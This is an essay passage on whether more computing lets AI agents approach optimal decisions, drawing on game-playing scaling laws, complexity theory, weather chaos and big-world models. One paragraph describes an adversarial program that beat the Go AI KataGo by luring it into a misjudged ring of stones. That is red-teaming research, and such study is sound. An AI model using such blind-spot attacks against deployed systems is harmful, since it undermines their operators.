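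*Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022) reports similar experiments on Connect Four and Pentago. In Connect Four, players drop tokens into a vertical grid and try to get four in a row. In Pentago, they try to get five in a row and end each turn by rotating a quarter of the board. A player has up to seven possible moves per turn in Connect Four and up to 288 in Pentago.

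Despite this difference, the ratings in both games rose at the same rate, by about 220 points for each tenfold increase in training computation. That is less than half the rate in Hex. Neumann and Gros do not know why, but suggest the type of game or the networks' design might be responsible.

The gains continued steadily until the players approached perfect play, and then stopped. In Connect Four, the largest networks came within ten rating points of a program that plays perfectly, which means they would win about 49% of the points against it instead of half. Bigger networks could add almost nothing after that, so computation no longer limited performance.

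In Oware, an African game of moving seeds between pits, the largest networks broke this pattern by playing worse than medium-sized ones, even though a larger network can represent any strategy that a smaller one can. In 2022 Neumann and Gros suspected that the way the program encoded the board was the cause.

In later work, *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), Neumann and Gros found the same decline in checkers. They also showed that the Oware networks had not simply reached perfect play, because networks trained with different settings achieved higher ratings. Their new explanation was that players in both games remove pieces until few are left, so many different games end in the same few positions. The larger networks got better at judging these common endings, which even a simple search can handle, but worse at judging openings, which matter far more.

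The evidence for this explanation is clearer in Oware than in checkers, but it is incomplete, since leaving the late positions out of training does not solve the problem by itself. Still, the decline shows that extra computing can make a player worse in a game whose rules never change. The fifth premise of the convergence argument, that more computing narrows the optimality gap, depends on a training method that uses the computing well.

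### Superhuman but not perfect

A program can beat every human and still be far from perfect. The checkers program Chinook was much stronger than any person by 1996, but Schaeffer's team took another eleven years to find a strategy that provably never loses.

Solved games let researchers look for mistakes that no human opponent would have noticed. *Gardner's chess* is chess on a 5 × 5 board. *Gardner's Minichess Variant is solved* (2013) proves that it is a draw, using an adapted version of the chess program Stockfish. The perfect openings also revealed positions that Stockfish misjudged, and the same kinds of error occurred on the ordinary 8 × 8 board. Stockfish has improved a great deal since then, so this is evidence of how errors can go unnoticed, not of its present strength.

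Tablebases have also exposed mistakes by the best human players. In the ninth game of the 1984 world championship match between Karpov and Kasparov, only one move by Black at a critical moment would have saved the draw. Analysts took about thirty years to establish this convincingly. The new eight-piece tables confirm it, Lichess reports, and anyone can now look up the answer at once.

Programs' mistakes seem concentrated in positions they rarely meet. In Connect Four, Neumann and Gros found that networks judged the most common positions most accurately, even though these come early in the game and are the hardest to calculate. The networks made larger errors in rarer positions that a conventional search would solve easily. Takizawa suspects a similar weakness in Edax, which sometimes needed a lot of computation to solve lopsided positions that would seldom arise in a real game.

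An opponent can exploit this by steering the game towards unfamiliar positions. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings without being better at Go in general. It tricked KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, which KataGo wrongly treated as safe until it was too late to save them. Human experts learned to use the same trick without a computer's help. The weakness persisted even after KataGo had trained against the attack.

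An average rating can hide a very large optimality gap in particular situations. KataGo earned its rating against opponents who played normal Go, so the rating gave little indication of how KataGo would do against someone searching for its blind spots.

### Making games hard again

People often change a game's starting conditions when it becomes too easy for its players. Checkers players did this because they found the standard opening "boring", in the words of Schaeffer and colleagues. In tournaments, the first three moves are now chosen at random, which often leaves one side in a harder position.

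From the normal starting position, most chess games between the strongest programs end in draws, and so do most top-level correspondence games, in which players can generally consult programs. Draws make it hard to tell which player is stronger, so testers often start programs from unbalanced openings that give White a clear advantage and have each program play both sides.

One such test, posted in *Tablebase suggestion*, played two copies of Stockfish against each other over 50,000 fast games, starting from openings of this kind. Only one copy could consult tablebases for endings with up to six pieces. Just 45% of the games were draws, but the tablebases made no measurable difference to the results. A lack of perfect knowledge of those endings apparently did not limit Stockfish, at least at that speed.

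The two copies were no less evenly matched when the openings were unbalanced. The copy with the better side won most of the decisive games. In more than half of the pairs of games that finished level, each copy won once. Making a task harder can reveal differences between agents, but it can also make it equally harder for all of them.

In both games, people chose to make the task harder, though the rules did not require it. This supports the reply's third premise, that difficulty grows with capacity, but only where someone has a reason to keep raising the difficulty. Players want an interesting contest, and testers want to rank their programs. Someone who only needs a problem to stay solved has no such reason. For example, anyone who needs the result of a seven-piece chess ending can keep using the 2018 tables indefinitely.

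### From the board to the open world

The tables stay correct because the rules of chess don't change. If an AI manager worked out the best price for every product in a shop, its list could be out of date as soon as a competitor opened across the street. The manager would have to redo the calculation, and might need to consider products and customers that had not existed before.

Both players in chess, checkers and Hex can also see everything about the current position. The shop's manager, like Simon's house seller, lacks information that computing alone cannot supply. Retrograde analysis requires knowing where every move leads, and sales records do not show what customers would have paid at a different price.

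The exchange rate from Hex is also hard to apply to tasks whose growth cannot be described by one number. A 7 × 7 Hex board differs from a 6 × 6 board only in having a few more cells, but a business that opens a second shop may face new laws, new suppliers and staff who disagree with one another. Nobody can count how many "board sizes" that adds, so Jones's figure of 1.2 cannot predict whether ten times the computing would be enough. Researchers can still use the same method elsewhere, comparing how much an agent gains from computing with how much it loses when the task grows.

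Even that comparison is harder without a known perfect score. In Connect Four, Neumann and Gros could check that ratings had levelled off because the players were nearly perfect, but in Oware they needed to train more networks to show that the decline had another cause. If a shop's profits stopped rising as its manager got more computing, the owner would have no perfect player to compare the manager with, and would struggle to tell whether the manager had found the best possible plan or had the same kind of problem as the Oware networks.

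## How fast does difficulty grow as tasks get larger or longer?

Computer scientists measure how hard a kind of problem is by how quickly the number of steps grows with the problem's size. This rate can differ greatly between tasks in the same business. For a shop with 20 suppliers, checking one invoice from each takes 20 checks and comparing every pair of suppliers takes 190 comparisons, but deciding which suppliers to buy from means choosing among 2^20 combinations, or about a million. With 40 suppliers, there are 40 invoices, 780 pairs and about a trillion combinations.

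The number of invoices grows *linearly*, in proportion to the number of suppliers n. The number of pairs grows roughly as n². Both are *polynomial*, because growth of the form n^k with a fixed k is polynomial, and linear growth is the simplest case. The number of combinations grows *exponentially*, because each new supplier doubles it.

### What a thousand times the computing buys

The table shows how much larger a problem an agent can handle in the same time if its computer becomes a thousand times faster.

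| Steps for a problem of size n | Effect of a thousandfold increase | New limit if the old one was 100 |
|---|---|---|
| n | Size times 1,000 | 100,000 |
| n² | Size times about 32 | About 3,200 |
| n³ | Size times 10 | 1,000 |
| 2^n | Size plus about 10 | About 110 |
| 10^n | Size plus 3 | 103 |

Multiplying the available computation multiplies the manageable task size if difficulty grows polynomially with size, but only adds to it if difficulty grows exponentially. In Hex, each added row and column took about seven times as much training, so a thousandfold increase in computation adds about three and a half rows and columns to the manageable board.

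Whether difficulty keeps pace with computing therefore depends on the growth law as well as on how ambitious people become. Doubling n from 100 to 200 takes 8 times the computing under the n³ law, which a few years of cheaper hardware might supply, but about 10^30 times under the 2^n law.

A better method can slow the growth in computing steps as a task gets larger. Multiplying two n × n grids of numbers, which neural networks do constantly, takes about n³ steps by the textbook method. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI published a method that takes about n^(9/4) steps. His *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) reports that OpenAI proved the next month that no method can have a lower exponent. With the new method, a thousandfold increase in computing allows grids about 22 times as wide, compared with 10 times for the textbook method.

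Growth laws leave out constant factors, though. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay that disputes the use of complexity theory to dismiss the risks of AI, notes that a simple method with a worse growth law can easily beat a sophisticated one at the problem sizes people use in practice.

### Simon's travelling salesman

Simon wrote in 1976 that the number of possible routes in the travelling-salesman problem "simply outraces the capacities of computers, present and prospective". He concluded that a theory of rationality for such problems has to be about efficient ways of finding good solutions.

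A round trip through n stops has (n − 1)!/2 possible routes, because the starting point and direction don't matter. Ten stops give 181,440 routes, and 20 give about 6 × 10^16. A computer that checks a billion routes a second can try them all in a fraction of a millisecond for 10 stops, but needs nearly two years for 20. A computer a thousand times faster would finish 20 stops in 17 hours, but in two years it could check every route for at most 22 stops.

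A program can find the salesman's shortest route without checking every route. Once he has visited a certain set of stops and is standing at the last of them, the order of the earlier visits doesn't affect the rest of the trip, so the program can keep only the shortest way of reaching each such situation. For n stops, this takes about n² × 2^n steps, or less than half a second for 20 stops at a billion steps a second. But the number of steps still grows exponentially, and even the best methods that work for every map take roughly 2^n steps, according to *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow.

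Mathematicians have found the shortest possible walk around 81,998 bars in South Korea, though by that law even a tour of 1,000 stops should be hopeless. In December 2024 they sent the walking times to Keld Helsgaun, whose program LKH shortens a tour by repeatedly swapping a few of its links for better ones. Within an hour he had a tour lasting 15,399,990 seconds, according to the University of Waterloo. The next day he merged 47 tours into one of 15,386,177 seconds, or about 178 days.

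The team then proved that no other order would save even one second of the estimated walking time, according to ZME Science's *The perfect pub crawl*. The tour Helsgaun found in the first hour was therefore within 0.09% of the optimum.

To prove that a tour is the shortest, the program first relaxes the rules, for instance by letting the salesman use half of one link and half of another. The best relaxed solution can't be longer than the best real tour, so its length is a lower bound. The program then adds rules that exclude impossible solutions. For example, if six stops form two distant triangles, the relaxed solution may be two separate loops, so the program requires at least two links between the triangles, which raises the bound. When the bound equals the length of a known tour, that tour must be the shortest.

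Each relaxed problem is easy, but there can be very many of them. In an earlier project, Cook, Espinoza and colleagues used 250 years of computer time, spread over many processors, to find the shortest walk around 49,687 British pubs. Solving their previous, smaller pub tour had taken ten months.

*Complexity no Bar to AI* mentions an exact solution for a tour of 85,900 stops, slightly more than in the Korean tour, and a world tour of 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474% of the optimum by 2007. The group that computed the Korean bar tour has since produced a route through 1,331,906,450 stars that is at most 0.38% longer than the shortest possible, according to *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea*, a discussion started by geeknews.

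### Worst cases, typical cases and near misses

The 2^n law describes the worst possible map, and real maps are usually much easier to solve. There are about 10^822 ways to order a tour of 383 Korean mountains, but a desktop computer found the shortest in 0.88 seconds, according to the University of Waterloo's *More Tours of South Korea*. Neighbouring mountains mostly belong next to each other on the tour, so the program can rule out nearly all of the orders without checking each one.

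Finding a nearly optimal answer is also much easier than finding the best one and proving that it is the best. In the Korean case, the final tour was ready on the second day, and all the computing after that went into the proof. Computing power therefore stopped limiting the choice of route long before the proof was finished.

Simon's example is therefore weaker than it looked in 1976. A delivery company that stops searching after an hour is still satisficing, but its solution may be within a tenth of a percent of optimal.

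However, that gap only measures the tour against estimated walking times from route-planning software. An average error of one second per leg would add up to nearly 23 hours over the whole tour, while Helsgaun's first tour was less than four hours longer than the best one. If the errors vary from street to street, a different order may actually be the fastest. The best tour is therefore an example of Simon's exact optimum in a simplified world, and more computing won't improve the estimates.

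### When good enough is hard too

Satisficing saves effort only if good solutions are easier to find than the best one. For some problems, the saving disappears once the standard rises even slightly above a certain threshold.

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a program can check a proof of "yes" in polynomial time. For example, a program can easily check that a given route is shorter than 500 miles. A problem is *NP-hard* if a polynomial-time method for solving it would yield polynomial-time methods for everything in NP. The travelling-salesman problem is NP-hard, and most computer scientists believe that no polynomial-time method for solving it exists.

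Suppose a museum wants to guard at least one end of every corridor with as few guards as possible. A simple approach is to find a corridor with no guard at either end, put one at each end, and repeat until every corridor is covered. The corridors chosen this way share no ends, so any valid plan needs a different guard for each of them. The approach therefore never uses more than twice the minimum number of guards.

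According to the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), OpenAI proved in September 2026 that guaranteeing anything better than twice the minimum, even 1.99 times, is NP-hard. An agent whose aspiration level is twice the minimum can stop almost at once, but if it requires 1.99 times the minimum, some museums may be too hard for any computer to solve.

OpenAI also proved the *Unique Games Conjecture*, which Subhash Khot had proposed. A unique game is a set of variables with constraints between pairs of them, and in each constraint, the value of one variable leaves exactly one acceptable value for the other. If all the constraints can hold at once, the game is easy to solve by trying each value for one variable and following the constraints to the others. But if a few constraints have to fail, the theorem implies that it is NP-hard to tell games in which 99% of the constraints can hold from games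 in which at most 1% can. The same is true of any other pair of percentages, however close to 100 and 0, if the variables have enough possible values.

The theorem matters because it implies that many other optimization problems are NP-hard to approximate even slightly better than a standard technique already does, as Aaronson explains in *The Mathocalypse*. One such problem is dividing people into two teams so that as many pairs of rivals as possible are on opposite sides. A known method guarantees about 88% of the best possible number, and guaranteeing any higher percentage is NP-hard.

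These results are still about worst cases, and a particular museum's layout may make the minimum obvious, as the Korean mountains did. But the results show that lowering the standard does not always make a hard problem tractable.

They also depend on the unproven belief that NP-hard problems take more than polynomial time. The closest result concerns two quantities calculated from a grid of numbers, the *determinant* and the *permanent*. Both combine products made by taking one number from each row and column, so a 20 × 20 grid gives about 2.4 × 10^18 products. The determinant subtracts half of them, which allows a shortcut of a few thousand steps, while the permanent adds them all. In November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI proved that no formula-like calculation using only addition and multiplication can find the permanent in a polynomial number of steps (Aaronson, 2026, *I've been drinking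 wine in my kitchen*).

### Problems that turned out easier

Simon's 1976 essay also discusses finding the cheapest diet that provides enough of every nutrient, a problem that computers solve well. The diet's cost is the sum of each food's price times its quantity, and the amount of each nutrient is a similar sum that must reach some minimum. Problems of this form, called *linear programs*, include the relaxed problems that mathematicians use to prove that a tour is the shortest.

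Researchers have long known how to solve linear programs in polynomial time, but the guaranteed limit on the number of arithmetic operations depended on how many digits the data contained. If prices were given to ten decimal places instead of two, solving the program might take more operations, and each could take longer. In November 2026, OpenAI found a *strongly polynomial* method, for which the limit depends only on the number of variables and constraints. The mathematician Sophie Huiberts writes in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that this settled one of the two big open problems in optimization.

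The other concerned the *simplex method*, a popular way of solving linear programs. The constraints enclose a many-sided shape, and the method moves along its edges from corner to corner until it reaches the best one. According to the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, a reasonably short path connects any two corners. OpenAI disproved the conjecture on the same day, so a simplex method that only moves along edges cannot always finish in polynomial time. Kalai (2026), who had led an online attempt to settle the conjecture in 2010, welcomed the disproof in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*.

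Hardly anyone will notice a practical effect from OpenAI's construction. Huiberts reports that the smallest shape it produces has 10^(10^19) dimensions, and that real software uses tricks the conjecture leaves out. In a talk earlier in the year, *Analyzing the simplex method by-the-book, or, what theory can learn from practice*, Huiberts (2026) described the simplex method as much faster than theory could explain.

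A breakthrough in the opposite direction also had little practical effect. *3-SAT* asks whether n true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C". Researchers had assumed that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. They called this the *exponential time hypothesis* and used it to derive many other hardness results. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026 with a method whose exponent grows slightly more slowly than n. A simpler refutation followed within a month, according to John D. Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026).

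However, Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's method tries every combination unless the problem has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store. Computational Complexity notes that the method also doesn't help with the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT creates far too many variables.

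A large enough problem can be out of reach even if its difficulty grows only polynomially. Kalai also reports a polynomial-time algorithm for finding perfect strategies in two-player games with chance but no hidden information. But the number of steps is polynomial in the number of positions, and chess has at least 10^40 positions.

### Chaos and the weather

Some tasks get harder because they extend further into the future. In a *chaotic* system, small differences grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubles every τ days, an initial error e grows to e × 2^(t/τ) after t days. The forecast is useful until the error reaches some tolerable size E, which takes

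T = τ × log₂(E/e)

days. If errors double every two days, halving the initial error buys two more days, and making it a thousand times smaller buys about 20. Each extra day requires measurements about 1.4 times as precise.

Weather is harder to predict than this formula implies. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors in small features, such as individual clouds, grow much faster than errors in large ones, such as storm systems, so measuring ever smaller features extends the forecast by less and less. If successive halvings of the error added two days, then one day, then half a day and so on, the total gain could never exceed four days. Meteorologists usually put the limit for forecasting day-to-day weather at about two weeks, however much computing they have.

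Weather forecasters have not reached it yet. Since about 1980 they have gained roughly one day of lead time per decade, so today's six-day forecast is about as good as the five-day forecast of ten years ago. Over the same period, their computers became more than a million times faster, and satellites gave them far better data. Halving the spacing of a weather model's grid in all three dimensions creates eight times as many points. The model usually also has to take time steps half as long, so the total work increases 16-fold.

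AI models have greatly reduced the computation needed for weather forecasts. They learn patterns from decades of past weather instead of solving the equations of physics for every forecast. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts put its first AI model into regular service in February 2025. The Centre estimated that the model used about a thousandth of the energy of the physics-based model per forecast and was up to 20% more accurate on some measures. Forecasters can use the saved computation for more runs with slightly different starting conditions, which show how uncertain a forecast is but can't replace missing measurements.

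Chaos doesn't clearly support either side of the argument about cheap computing. Even a perfectly rational agent couldn't make a detailed forecast for next month, so chaos limits what it can achieve as well as what real agents can. This may narrow the optimality gap, since an agent gains little by planning for details that nobody could foresee. If unpredictability stops the planning horizon from growing, a search that keeps getting deeper will eventually reach it. But a perfectly rational agent would know the exact probability of every outcome given its information, while real forecasters can only estimate these probabilities from a limited number of runs.

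People can sometimes avoid having to predict or calculate. *Complexity no Bar to AI* gives the example of a warehouse robot that navigates worse than a human. The owner can put white lines or barcode tags on the floor so that the robot can always locate itself, which makes the task easier without extra computing.

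## Does the environment become more complex as the agent becomes more capable?

Nobody can simplify most of the world for an agent the way a warehouse owner can simplify a warehouse for a robot. The computer scientists Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton offer the most ambitious modern version of Simon's reply. They think the world will usually be far too big for the agents in it. According to their *big world hypothesis* (2024), the agent in many decision problems is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment, so it can't perceive the whole state of the world or store the best action for every state. It has to rely on approximations and keep revising them.

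The idea comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent uses rewards to learn which actions work. *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (2022) already described agents interacting with "a vastly more complex world". In a 2023 talk summarized by Amii, an AI institute in Alberta, Javed argued that in many problems an agent could not represent the best policy even with unlimited data. He also showed that learning methods that work well for networks with plenty of spare capacity can fail on such problems.

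Javed and Sutton expect the world to stay bigger than the agent even as computers grow. Jeen's doctoral thesis, *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2024), gives their two reasons. The first is that cheaper computing allows finer sensors, which produce more data to model. Jeen adds that smartphone cameras can now generate more data in a week than OpenAI used to train its GPT-3 language model. The second is that the world will contain more sophisticated agents, which are harder to predict. However, an agent may not need to model all of this added complexity.

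### An agent made of cells

In *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) set out to prove that an agent is always smaller than its world, whatever its capacity. They start from the fact that an agent is part of its world. A robot's computer, for example, is a physical object like everything around it.

Their example of such a world is Conway's Game of Life, an endless grid of cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a living cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. The grid is *universal*, meaning that with the right starting pattern it can carry out any computation a computer can. It is also *local*, because the same rule applies everywhere and uses only adjacent cells.

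Since the grid can run any program, it can run an agent. Lewandowski and colleagues represent the agent as an *automaton*, a machine with a finite number of internal states. Separate groups of cells hold its state, its inputs and its outputs. The grid's ordinary rule carries out each step as the agent reads its inputs, updates its state and produces an output.

They then prove two results. The first is that if the rest of the grid can affect the agent's internal cells only through its input cells, the agent faces a *partially observable Markov decision process*. This is the standard model of a problem in which the next state depends on the current state and the agent's action, but the agent sees only part of the state. Here, there are infinitely many possible states because the grid has no edge.

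Second, a finite agent cannot produce every possible behaviour. An agent with ten internal cells has 2^10, or 1,024, states. If its input never changes, it must return to an earlier state within 1,024 steps and then repeat itself, so it can't produce a pattern with a longer cycle. Twenty cells would raise the limit to about a million steps, but some patterns would still be too long.

The proof covers agents of any size, but it assumes much of its conclusion by placing a finite agent in an endless world. It also doesn't show that the world's extra size matters to the agent. A thermostat in the same grid might only need to turn on a heater whenever its input cell indicated cold. It could do this perfectly with one or two internal states, even though there are infinitely many other behaviours it could never produce.

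Much of the grid's complexity also never reaches the agent's input cells. A perfectly rational agent in the same position would lack the same information, so this hidden complexity does not widen the optimality gap.

### A goal that always needs more capacity

Lewandowski and colleagues also propose a goal for which extra capacity always helps. They call it *interactivity*, and an agent scores highly on it if its behaviour is complicated but predictable from its past. Let K(x) be the length of the shortest program that outputs x, and K(x | y) the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given y. Then:

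interactivity = K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour | past behaviour)

An agent that outputs zeros forever scores almost nothing, because a very short program can produce the zeros without using the past. An agent that flips coins also scores almost nothing, because using the past flips doesn't shorten the program for the next ones. A high score requires behaviour that takes a long program to produce from scratch but a short one given what came before.

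The paper proves that the best possible score rises roughly in proportion to the agent's capacity, and that an agent that stops learning scores less than it could. However, the proof assumes the agent produces the whole record of behaviour, although the paper's definition of behaviour includes the agent's inputs. If the environment kept repeating the same long random sequence, even a tiny agent would get a high score, so the upper limit is most convincing for an agent that generates its own inputs.

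The agent in the experiment has no outside world. It is a neural network that receives its own previous action, a list of 1,000 numbers, and produces the next one. A simple predictor forecasts the coming actions. The agent's score is the error of a frozen copy of the predictor minus the error of a copy that keeps learning. To keep scoring, the agent has to keep producing patterns that the predictor hasn't learned yet but can learn.

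Lewandowski and colleagues compared a *deep linear network*, which multiplies its input by one grid of numbers after another, with a nonlinear network that also replaced negative values with zero between these steps. Nonlinear networks can represent far more functions, since a stack of linear layers can compute only what a single linear layer could. But the nonlinear network's score collapsed, and its actions had no predictable structure. The linear network kept its score up by producing slowly changing waves. It did a little better when made wider and much better when made deeper.

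As with the Oware networks, extra capacity helped only a design that could use it. The experiment has no environment, so it can't show whether real environments outgrow agents. Interactivity is also an unusual goal because a bigger agent can always achieve a higher score, whereas Hex has a perfect result that extra capacity can't improve.

### What does doubling the capacity buy?

Another way to define a big world is by how slowly an agent's errors shrink as its capacity grows. In *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024) measure an agent's capacity c by how much information about the past it can retain. L(c) is the lowest average prediction error possible at that capacity, relative to predictions based on the entire past. An environment is *k-complex* if L(c) shrinks in proportion to 1/c^k. In a 1-complex environment, doubling the capacity halves this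 error. In the usual test problems for agents that keep learning, by contrast, a large agent soon has little left to gain.

Kumar and colleagues illustrate this with *Rule 110*, which updates a row of zeros and ones. At each step, a 0 takes the value of its right-hand neighbour, and a 1 becomes 0 only when both neighbours are 1. Like the Game of Life, this rule can carry out any computation.

In the experiment, the row had 32 cells joined in a ring. A neural network received the states of 16 of them and had to predict those same cells between one and 16 steps ahead. Since influence spreads by one cell per step, the hidden cells can affect only the two end cells after one step, but all 16 after eight. The longer predictions were harder, and doubling the network's capacity roughly halved the error on them.

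A ring of 32 cells has only about four billion possible states, though, so a large enough agent could master it. Kumar and colleagues note that an agent with unlimited capacity could capture the behaviour of the whole ring, including the hidden cells, from its full history. They also chose this environment because it had the properties they wanted, so we can't infer from the result how quickly errors shrink in the real world.

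Even in a 1-complex world, the optimality gap would close. Each tenfold increase in capacity would cut the error to a tenth, from 1 to 0.1 to 0.01. Capacity would still limit the agent at every stage, but its predictions would approach the best possible. For the gap to stay open, the world would have to get harder too. If the error is D/c, where D is the world's difficulty and c is the agent's capacity, D must grow at least as fast as c.

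### Small worlds and big worlds

*Learning in a Small/Big World* (Leung, 2020) presents an economic model of learning with limited memory and analyzes what happens when both the agent's memory and the number of possible situations grow. The agent has to find out which of N possible situations it is in. In each period it receives a noisy signal and makes a guess, but it has only M memory states. A *Bayesian* agent, which correctly updates the probability of every situation after each signal, would eventually learn the truth.

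Suppose a shop's manager wants to know whether customers care more about cheap bread or cheap butter, and each day's sales point to the right answer two times out of three. With two memory states, the manager's best strategy is to believe the latest day's sales, which are wrong a third of the time. A third memory state lets the manager be unsure. The best strategy is then to move from "unsure" to a confident answer when a day's sales support it, but to give up a confident answer only occasionally when sales contradict it. This can bring the share of wrong guesses as close to a fifth as the manager likes.

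In a small world, where M is much larger than N, the best agent behaves almost exactly like a Bayesian. For any fixed N, its losses shrink at least exponentially as M/N grows.

Suppose the number of situations, N, grows in proportion to M^h, where M is the number of memory states. If h is below 1, memory grows faster than complexity and the agent's losses vanish. If h is 1 or more, complexity grows at least as fast as memory, and the agent ends up almost always wrong if the probability is spread fairly evenly over the situations. This happens because each situation still gets only a few memory states while the number of wrong answers it could be confused with keeps growing. When computing and the planning horizon grew at the same rate, the number of missed steps stayed the same, but in Leung's model the agent keeps getting worse when memory and complexity grow at the same rate.

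This result depends on no situation being much more likely than the others. If one situation has a probability of one half, the agent can always guess that one and be right half the time, no matter how many others there are.

Limited memory can also change what the best agent does. Suppose there are three equally likely situations and three memory states, and each signal points to the true situation half the time and to each of the others a quarter of the time. An agent that assigns one memory state to each situation is right 50% of the time, while one that ignores the third situation and uses all three states to tell the first two apart is right about 53% of the time. With enough memory, ignoring a situation no longer improves accuracy.

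N counts only situations that call for different actions. Leung's limit on the agent's losses does not depend on the number of possible signals, so richer data alone need not make the problem harder. But richer data does harm an agent that only stores the latest signals. With a million memory states, such an agent can remember the last six signals if there are ten possible ones, but only the last two if there are a thousand. An agent that records how strongly the evidence favours each answer doesn't have this problem.

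However, Leung's agent has limited memory and unlimited time to learn about a situation that never changes. The theorem therefore supports the general form of Simon's reply but doesn't show how fast N grows in practice.

### Compact solutions

Jeen contrasts the big world hypothesis with the *platonic representation hypothesis*, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. They observed that as vision and language models get larger, their internal representations become more alike, even when the models are trained on different data for different purposes. Huh and colleagues think the models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

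They give three reasons: a network that has to perform many tasks has fewer workable solutions to choose from, a larger network is more likely to be able to represent the best solution, and training favours simple functions that explain the data. If they are right, one large model might eventually capture the regularities behind most problems and have capacity left over. Jeen suggests that an agent trained in a simulation that reflected these regularities could act in the real world without further practice.

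Hex is a good example of a task with a compact solution, since Jones's networks learned to play it almost perfectly despite the enormous number of possible games.

However, two networks with similar models might share the same mistakes. A world with a short description can also be hard to predict. Rule 110 takes only eight bits to write down, one for each combination of a cell and its two neighbours, but distant steps were still hard for the networks to predict. Jeen expects the world to remain big for agents in the short run and probably to get smaller in the long run.

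### The ant on the beach

Simon's best-known example of a complex environment is a beach with an ant crossing it. The ant's path is winding, but Simon suggested that the ant itself is quite simple. It might climb steep slopes at an angle and go around obstacles it can't climb, and the shape of the beach would explain the rest of the path's complexity.

The beach also contains far more detail than the ant needs. It has billions of grains of sand, but the ant's best route home depends on the ridges and stones in its way. If two beaches differ only by one grain behind a rock, the same route is best on both, so an ant heading home doesn't need to tell them apart, though an ant trying to map every grain would.

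Complexity in the world therefore limits an agent only if it affects which action best serves the agent's goal. The ant's beach could become endlessly more detailed without changing the number of situations that require different routes, which is what N measures in Leung's model. The big world hypothesis is easy to accept as a claim about total complexity, but Simon's reply depends on the stronger claim that goal-relevant complexity grows too.

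Greater capability can make the same surroundings simpler. A dog on a beach can step over almost everything that makes an ant turn. But the dog can also leave the beach and cross a road, so the difficulty it faces depends on where it wants to go.

### Which kinds of difficulty grow?

Finer sensing increases the amount of data, as Jeen's smartphone example shows. Leung's model gives a reason to doubt that this makes decisions harder, as long as the agent can pick out what matters. But finer sensing can still widen the optimality gap, because a perfectly rational agent may gain more from the extra data than the real agent does. Suppose loyalty cards give a shop's manager detailed information about each customer. The manager's profits might rise from £40,000 to £42,000, while a perfectly rational manager with the same information could increase profits from £55,000 to £60,000. The gap would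 then grow from £15,000 to £18,000.

Some experimental evidence suggests that having more available actions makes a task harder. Jeen compared ways of controlling heating and ventilation in three simulated buildings, using a pretrained agent as the benchmark. In the building with the most complex controls, which included continuous adjustment of the air flow, a simple rule-based controller caused about 50% more emissions than the benchmark. In an office with fewer controls it caused 19% more, and in a seminar centre it matched the benchmark.

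A learning agent with only three hours to explore beforehand came within 3% of the benchmark in the most complex building, but did worse than the simple rules in the other two. The extra controls apparently made the task too hard for simple rules but not for a more capable agent, but Jeen tested only three buildings, which also differed in other ways.

The evidence is weaker for larger human-made systems such as software. As with the shop's suppliers, the number of pairs of parts that might interfere with each other grows much faster than the number of parts. But how many of these pairs a programmer must consider depends on the task. Correcting a misspelt label involves none of them, but changing how the program stores dates may require checking hundreds of parts. Neither the formal models of big worlds nor Jeen's account of the hypothesis measures how quickly the relevant part of such a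 system grows.

Longer planning horizons have the clearest support, from the Rule 110 experiment and the Game of Life. In the Game of Life, a cell's state k steps from now can depend on (2k + 1)² cells today, which is 441 cells for ten steps and 40,401 for a hundred. Computing that state step by step takes roughly k³ updates, so a thousand times the computing allows a horizon about ten times as long. This assumes the agent can see all the cells involved, since more computing will not reveal hidden ones. A longer horizon also matters only if distant consequences affect the present choice, as they do when a shop's manager signs a ten-year lease but rarely do when the manager orders tomorrow's bread.

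## What happens when rivals get the same cheap computing?

Javed and Sutton expect the world to stay big partly because it will contain more capable agents. Unlike the sand on the ant's beach, a rival can buy faster computers too. If the AI managers of two competing shops each get ten times the computing, both may end up with no more customers than before.

### The Red Queen

The biologist Leigh Van Valen described a similar situation in *A New Evolutionary Law* (1973). He compared how long 25,000 groups of organisms had lasted, according to the Digital Atlas of Ancient Life's *Abiotic vs. biotic causes of macroevolution*. Within a group, a species' chance of dying out did not seem to depend on how long it had existed. Solé (2022), in *Revisiting Leigh Van Valen's "A New Evolutionary Law" (1973)*, writes this law as N(t) = N₀e^(−δt), where N₀ is the initial number of species, N(t) is the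 number left after t million years, and δ is a constant extinction rate. If δ is 0.1, half of the species disappear in about seven million years, and half of the rest disappear in the next seven million.

Modern mammals are as likely to become extinct as their ancestors were 200 million years ago, Solé reports. This was puzzling, because natural selection ought to make species better at surviving. Van Valen argued that it happens because a species' surroundings consist largely of other species, which are also evolving. If prey become faster, their predators need better sight or more speed, and neither side ends up safer. He named the idea after the Red Queen in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, who tells Alice that in her country people must run as fast as they can "to keep in the same place".

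Van Valen later argued in *Evolution as a zero sum game for energy* that organisms compete for a roughly constant supply of energy, so one can gain only if others lose.

Biologists still dispute how widely the idea applies. Solé notes that the constant extinction rate is controversial, and that over long periods, changes in climate and geology may matter more than competition. Vermeij and Roopnarine (2013), in *Reining in the Red Queen*, modelled three interacting species and found that all three kept adapting in only a very small minority of possible outcomes.

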